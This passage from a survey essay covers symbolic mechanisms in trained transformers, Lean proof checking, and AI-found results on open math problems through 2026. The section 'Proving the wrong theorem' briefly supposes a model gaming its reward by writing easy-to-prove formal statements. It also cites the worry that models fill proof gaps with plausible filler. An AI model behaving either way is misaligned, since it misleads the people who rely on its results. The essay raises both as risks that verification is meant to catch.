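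Yang and colleagues examined 13 models from four families. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models got nearly every answer right with ten examples, and all of them had the three kinds of head in the same order. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no clear symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in analogies between strings of letters and in analogies about synonyms and antonyms, but the particular heads differed. The heads for letter strings overlapped with those for ABA and ABB, while for synonyms and antonyms the correlations were low or even negative. The models therefore seem to reuse the same sequence of stages more than the same heads.

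Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt grew. The circuit was already working well before the models became accurate, and individual heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Activations from the middle stage also worked in prompts that shared no tokens with the original, as expected if they carry a variable.

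Completing the pattern is a guess from two examples, not a deduction, because the third group could break it. But the step depends on the form of the groups and works for whatever tokens fill them, so it meets one requirement for logical inference that bare association fails.

### Learning to follow assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how a network learns a task that combines variables with chaining. Each program has 16 assignments and a final question. If the lines include b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the question is about z, the answer is 8. Chains have up to four steps, and programs also contain distracting chains that don't lead to the answer. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from random weights on 450,000 programs.

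| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | gives some number |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | mostly gives the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | follows the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase works fairly well because long chains tend to begin near the top of a program. When the answer was on line 1, the network was right over 90% of the time.

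Patching showed that the general method mostly didn't replace the shortcut. To follow a number through the network, Wu and colleagues ran each program again with a different number at the start of the chain and copied activations from that run. In the finished network, if the answer is on line 1, the number usually still goes straight to the final position after the first layer. Otherwise it moves along the chain, from the line b = 8 to q = b and then z = q, mostly in layers 6 to 9. One head helps with both the second and third steps, so the network doesn't have a separate mechanism for each. The general method overrides the line 1 shortcut where it would fail, while the shortcut for line 2 faded during training.

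The network stores names and numbers in different parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87% of the time. But the network keeps no complete table of variables. A simple classifier given the activations after each line could recover the program's whole state less than 9% of the time.

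How well the method generalises depends on where the answer is in the program. A network trained without a tenth of the possible letter-number pairs learned just as well, so it had not memorised pairs. When the answer came after the first two lines, the original network also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, though it had trained on at most four. This test is easier than it sounds, because a 13-step chain fills most of a program of the usual length and leaves few other numbers to confuse with the answer. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell as chains grew longer and dropped sharply for programs much shorter or longer than those in training. In these cases the network still used its old shortcut, which had never been reliable on programs unlike those in training.

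### What makes the mechanisms emerge

Transformers have features that seem made for variables, such as queries and keys that are separate from the values they retrieve. Li and Webb (2026) asked in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* whether such features matter more than the training data. They trained networks from scratch on the patterns ABA and ABB. Each prompt contained one complete group and one unfinished group.

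To measure how symbolic each network was, they averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts made of the same tokens, and exchanged one average for the other in new prompts. Their measure, the flip rate, is the percentage of these new prompts in which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

| What varied | Least diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
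|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The networks with 200 examples failed to generalise. Those in the last row all did well on ordinary tests. When every token is tied to a role, half the tokens occur only as A and half only as B, so the network can recognise the rule by associating the third token with its role, without comparing it with the others. Li and Webb distinguished this association from comparison by reversing the roles in the test. Networks trained on fully tied tokens failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, but with a much larger vocabulary networks did well however many tokens were tied, presumably because one comparison is easier to learn than thousands of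 separate associations.

Longer training could make up for a lack of diversity. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that this network was too small for the statistical solution. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also found that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

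Architecture made little difference to the flip rate. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer, one at a time. The flip rate stayed at 100% without shared weights across positions and when queries, keys and values were identical. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the multiplication of queries by keys. An ordinary layered network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 steps to become fully accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. A second task, on binding names to attributes, gave similar results. The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when tokens were tied to roles, and was 100% for both kinds of network when they were not.

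The networks were small and the prompts very short. With only two rules, the state that flips needs to hold just one yes-or-no fact, and Li and Webb don't know how the network without attention uses it. Their transformers also developed only the first of the three stages found in the large models. Instead of symbolic induction and retrieval heads, they had a step that rotates the activations so that the right token is where the output layer reads it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that varied data favours variables over associations, but weaker evidence that architecture wouldn't matter in a model that processes long texts.

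### Symbols, approximations or an implementation

These findings make it hard to maintain the first half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, that trained networks lack structured representations. There are three ways to describe the representations they have.

One interpretation is that they have real symbols. Yang and colleagues point out that the mark for A is largely the same whichever token fills the role, and that it refers to a token the network stores elsewhere. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens.

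McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted a version of Smolensky's tensor products to the vectors inside trained networks, learning one vector for each filler and one for each role. When they replaced the networks' own vectors with the fitted ones, the behaviour of seven language models changed little. They could also edit a model's internal representation of a sentence. After they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, a model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

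The fitted formula also worked for combinations missing from the fitting data, such as "scientist" as a subject when that data had the word only in other roles. This bears directly on systematicity, because it means the model builds its code for a scientist as subject from reusable parts. It doesn't show that a model could learn to use a word in a role the word never had in training, since this model's training data presumably included many sentences with scientists as subjects.

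Others would call these states approximations of symbols. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads keep some information about the particular token, which a true variable would not. Binding identifiers are also a matter of degree, whereas two symbols in a computer program are either the same or different. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two marks close together, the model confused the pairs and its accuracy fell towards 50%. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues thought the model probably implements only an approximate version of the three stages, and suggested that this might explain why believable content affects its reasoning. In the later version they leave the question open and note that people show the same effects, so human symbols may be approximate as well.

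The remaining description is that the networks implement a classical system. Wu and colleagues' network handles variables as an ordinary computer does, by using its residual stream as addressable memory, and it uses one attention head for several steps of a chain. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* takes this view further and develops a language for writing symbolic programs, with the aim of explaining both the successes and the limitations of transformers. The three-stage circuit also roughly fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's two-part definition of a classical system. Yang and colleagues accept that their results partly vindicate the classical side, since the networks seem to acquire these abilities only by developing symbol processing of their own. But the results are also evidence against the claim that symbol processing has to be innate.

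These descriptions are largely compatible, since an implementation can be approximate. For logic, how close the approximation is matters more than what it is called. The assignment network gets over 99.9% of familiar programs right but still fails on longer ones because of a shortcut it learned early in training, so it can use variables and chain steps, but its answers are not guaranteed to be correct.

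Fodor and McLaughlin asked why a mind has to be systematic, and Li and Webb's results suggest that it doesn't have to be. The same architecture learned a rule about roles when the training data was varied, and a list of associations when each token appeared in only one role. If that holds for larger networks, systematicity depends at least as much on a network's training data as on its architecture.

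## 2024 to December 2026: networks that write proofs and programs that check them

A network that has learned to use variables and chain steps may still give a wrong answer. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, because it accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A language model can therefore propose a proof based on what it learned from other proofs, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Unlike the logic program in DeepProbLog, which draws conclusions itself, a proof checker only tests the network's conclusions.

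### Modus ponens in one line

In Lean, modus ponens and its proof fit on one line:

```
theorem modus_ponens (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (a : A) : B := h a
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two propositions, `A` and `B`, along with a proof `h` of "if A then B" and a proof `a` of `A`. Its conclusion is `B`. The proof is `h a`. Lean treats a proof of "if A then B" as a function that turns any proof of `A` into a proof of `B`, so applying `h` to `a` gives a proof of `B`.

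Lean checks the line by confirming that h takes a proof of A, that a is such a proof, and that the result is a proof of B, as the statement requires. The check does not depend on what A is about or whether A is true in the world.

Affirming the consequent fails this check. If someone tries to prove A from h and a proof b of B by writing `h b`, Lean rejects it because h requires a proof of A. Lean accepts modus tollens. It represents "not B" as a function, here called nb, that turns a proof of B into a contradiction. The proof of "not A" is then `fun a => nb (h a)`, which turns any proof of A into a proof of B and that into a contradiction.

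The other three demands are just as easy to meet. If a premise is added, `h a` still proves B. A and B are variables, so the theorem holds for any pair of propositions, such as "it is raining" and "the streets are wet". If g is a proof of "if B then C", then `g (h a)` proves C, and chains of any length work the same way.

### Guessing with a checker

A network's mistakes do much less harm when a checker can catch them. Suppose only one in ten of a model's suggested steps is valid, and every valid step brings the proof closer to its goal. The chance of writing a correct 100-step proof in one attempt is then 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. But if a checker tests each step and the model tries again after every rejection, the proof takes about 1,000 suggestions on average, and the finished proof has no invalid steps.

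Real proofs are harder because most valid steps don't bring the proof closer to its goal. From A one can validly infer "A and A", then "A and A and A", and so on forever. Lean would accept all of these steps, but it doesn't check whether they are useful. The network has to choose a promising step, and a learned association between kinds of goals and kinds of steps helps it do so, even though the association proves nothing.

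The checker's results can also train the network. Suppose a model attempts a theorem eight times and Lean accepts two of the attempts. An accepted proof scores 1 and a rejected one 0, so the average is 0.25. A common form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) weights each attempt by its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for each accepted proof and −0.25 for each rejected one. Training then makes the tokens in the accepted proofs more likely and those in the rejected proofs less likely. If Lean rejects all eight, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so trainers need theorems that the model can prove some of the time.

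Training with a checker still strengthens some sequences of tokens over others, but it does so based on whether the arguments are logically valid, whereas training to predict text strengthens an invalid argument on a web page just as it does a valid one.

### From silver to gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six. Their 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold.

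Symbolic tools were central to both systems. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes AlphaProof as a language model that feeds a search through formal proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 as a language model paired with a program that makes deductions in geometry. People translated the problems into formal language before the systems started.

A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and human graders marked the proofs. The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* reported that the systems used no symbolic tools while solving the problems, though their training may have involved proof checkers or similar programs.

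### Open problems in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but from May 2026 language models also began to solve problems that had been open for decades. The first famous one was Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians thought that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. A general-purpose model at OpenAI found an infinite family of better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had also been open for more than fifty years. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the key was a prompt that told the model not to give up.

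The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is the clearest example of how different finding and checking can be. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together always go to different places. Keller conjectured that distant points must then go to different places too, so that another polynomial map can always undo the first.

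In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. It sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

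The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The map was hard to find. Its highest power is seven, so the determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which had to vanish. Tao points out that a polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so trying polynomials at random would be very unlikely to succeed. The example settled the question in three or more dimensions but left it open in two.

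Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that the check in Lean was finished by the next morning. How Claude found the counterexample is much less clear. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can confirm the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not tell from the announcement how Claude had done it, so he worked out how a person might have found a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026).

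### Long searches

The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and in August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes two sessions. In the first, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. In the second, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Two copies developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 looked for other ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The copies wrote hundreds of Python programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Claude and a member of staff later formalized the proof in Lean.

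Then, in September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that some groups of agents (copies of a model that work independently with tools) tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff steered the effort by moving agents onto the problem after a smaller group had solved a related one, and by passing useful ideas between groups. The proof arrived 88 hours after the first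 agents started and took about 130 billion output tokens, about 4,000 times as many as the work on the Riemann zeros.

A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. OpenAI mentions Lean only for this second stage, although agents that can run code could also have run a proof checker during the search.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to add up an infinite series of well-behaved flows so that the total breaks down. Their construction needed a force that wasn't smooth, and the remaining task was to remove that flaw.

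In July, Buzzard had thought that models could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because they tend to fill gaps with plausible filler. That worry was fair, and it is a reason to use Lean, which rejects gaps however plausible the filler sounds.

The table separates the tools that took part in each search from those that only checked the result.

| Result | Symbolic tools in the search | Check |
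|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver, 2024 | Lean and a geometry program | the same tools |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | none reported | human graders |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | unclear | outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | unclear | hand calculation and proof checkers |
| Riemann zeros, August 2026 | Python programs | copies of the model, mathematicians, Lean |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | agents could run code | Lean |

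Of these, only the 2024 systems definitely built their proofs inside a symbolic system.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Quanta Magazine calls checking that match the crucial part of verification that people still have to do.

In Lean's main mathematical library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. These conventions are consistent and convenient, but someone who forgets them can write a statement that differs from the intended one in a few cases. A mistake in the premises can be worse, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. A theorem that begins "let n be a number that is both even and odd" can be proved whatever its conclusion, even though it applies to no number.

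The formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem could have gone wrong in a similar way. If it had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, a proof would have passed the check without solving the prize problem, because the Madrid construction already allowed rough forces.

The same risk arises in training. If a model writes its own formal statements and is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof, training favours statements that are easy to prove, whether or not they match the original question. Digit recognisers could take a similar reasoning shortcut, misreading digits in ways that still satisfied a correct program.

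The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. An expert who has read the statement and the definitions it depends on doesn't have to read the proof to know that the theorem is true. For simple results, one can formalise the connecting facts as well. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked Claude's map in Isabelle, a different proof checker. They also proved there that the entries of the formal Jacobian were the right ones for this map, so the −2 is the determinant of the map's Jacobian and not just of a matrix someone typed in.

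People also have to check for gaps that the author has declared openly. Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which produces a warning, or add a new axiom that asserts the result. The formal proof about the Riemann zeros passed comparator, a standard tool that checks whether a proof matches a given statement and relies only on permitted axioms.

A proof that a program has checked can still be hard to read. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used language models to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can also break down. Scientific American reports that they verified this proof in Lean too. Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster calling the first version that a model produced "the most horrendous I have ever read".

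### Who can claim the results

Supporters of neurosymbolic AI see the olympiad systems as a success for their approach. Belle and Marcus argue that logical reasoning must still work when names or symbols change and must respect relations such as transitivity. They think language models may do well on tasks like those in their training but have trouble with slight variations, and conclude that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable".

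In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) argues that small errors build up when a network takes its own outputs as inputs, whereas explicit rules apply exactly, however long the chain. In December 2025 d'Avila Garcez judged that scaling up networks had failed as a route to general intelligence, and expected that models that write out their reasoning would continue to solve one task while failing at a very similar one. As a remedy, d'Avila Garcez prefers to go beyond attaching a checker and repeat a cycle of compiling rules into a network, training it and extracting the revised rules.

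*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* draws the opposite lesson. The essay is apparently by Andrew Lampinen, who took part in the 2025 debate as a researcher at Google DeepMind. It treats programs and proof checkers as external tools, like the paper in the 1986 account of symbol processing. On this view, a network that uses these tools still has the ideas, just as a mathematician does when using a computer algebra system. The essay's main evidence is the olympiad, where a system working in Lean won silver on problems that people had formalised for it. The following year, a system working in ordinary language won gold.

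That comparison shows that a model could reach gold without Lean, but language models also improved in the year between the two systems, so the higher score may not have come from giving up Lean.

The two views make different predictions. If a separate solver is necessary, models that reason in ordinary language should remain poor at problems unlike any they have seen, and their successes should depend on symbolic tools. If the solver is just a tool, general-purpose models should be able to find new proofs in ordinary language and should use programs much as people do, to calculate and check.

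The record since 2025 favours the second prediction on discovery. Models won the gold medals without symbolic tools during the contest, and no model could have memorised the answer to a problem that was still open. The Navier–Stokes proof was an ordinary mathematical argument before another model translated it into Lean. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling had failed, at least in mathematics. The neurosymbolic side has the better case on reliability. OpenAI and Anthropic both had their largest results checked in Lean, and the sign error in October shows that mistakes can get through without a complete check.

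Some of the disagreement would remain whatever the models did, because the sides define "neurosymbolic" differently. D'Avila Garcez counts a language model as neurosymbolic if it writes a program and has a computer execute it, or if its output goes to a proof checker, but not merely because it reads and writes symbols or because its network runs on an ordinary computer. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logical solver. On the broad definition, the systems behind the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results are neurosymbolic, but so is a mathematician using a laptop. That definition also makes the success of hybrids compatible with the essay's view that the ideas come from the network.

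A more direct test is to give the same task to systems with and without a symbolic part. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports such a test from Tufts University, in which robots had to solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best network-only system. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the networks never did. The hybrid also used far less energy. But its designers had built it for this kind of task, and Marcus agrees that a general system would have to work out for itself what each occasion needs. The networks in the test were models for controlling robots, so the result is weak evidence about models that write proofs.

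Researchers leaned towards hybrids before the 2026 results. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported in November 2025 that a large majority of surveyed members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that neural networks alone could match human intelligence. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagreed, arguing that methods built on human insight have repeatedly lost to general methods with more data and computing power. Each side can cite chess, where programs that learned from many games overtook those that followed human strategies, but the strongest program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a symbolic search through possible moves.

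Symbolic systems may also have shaped these networks during training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks now combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly, abilities that researchers once took as strong evidence that the mind is a symbolic system. It adds that the networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced, and mathematical text is a clear example. If training also rewarded a model for proofs that a checker accepted, the model may reason well without the checker only because it practised so much with it.

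A laboratory could measure the effects of checker feedback and code execution by training one model with feedback from a checker and another without it, then giving both the same open problems, with and without permission to run code. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports such a comparison when announcing its result.
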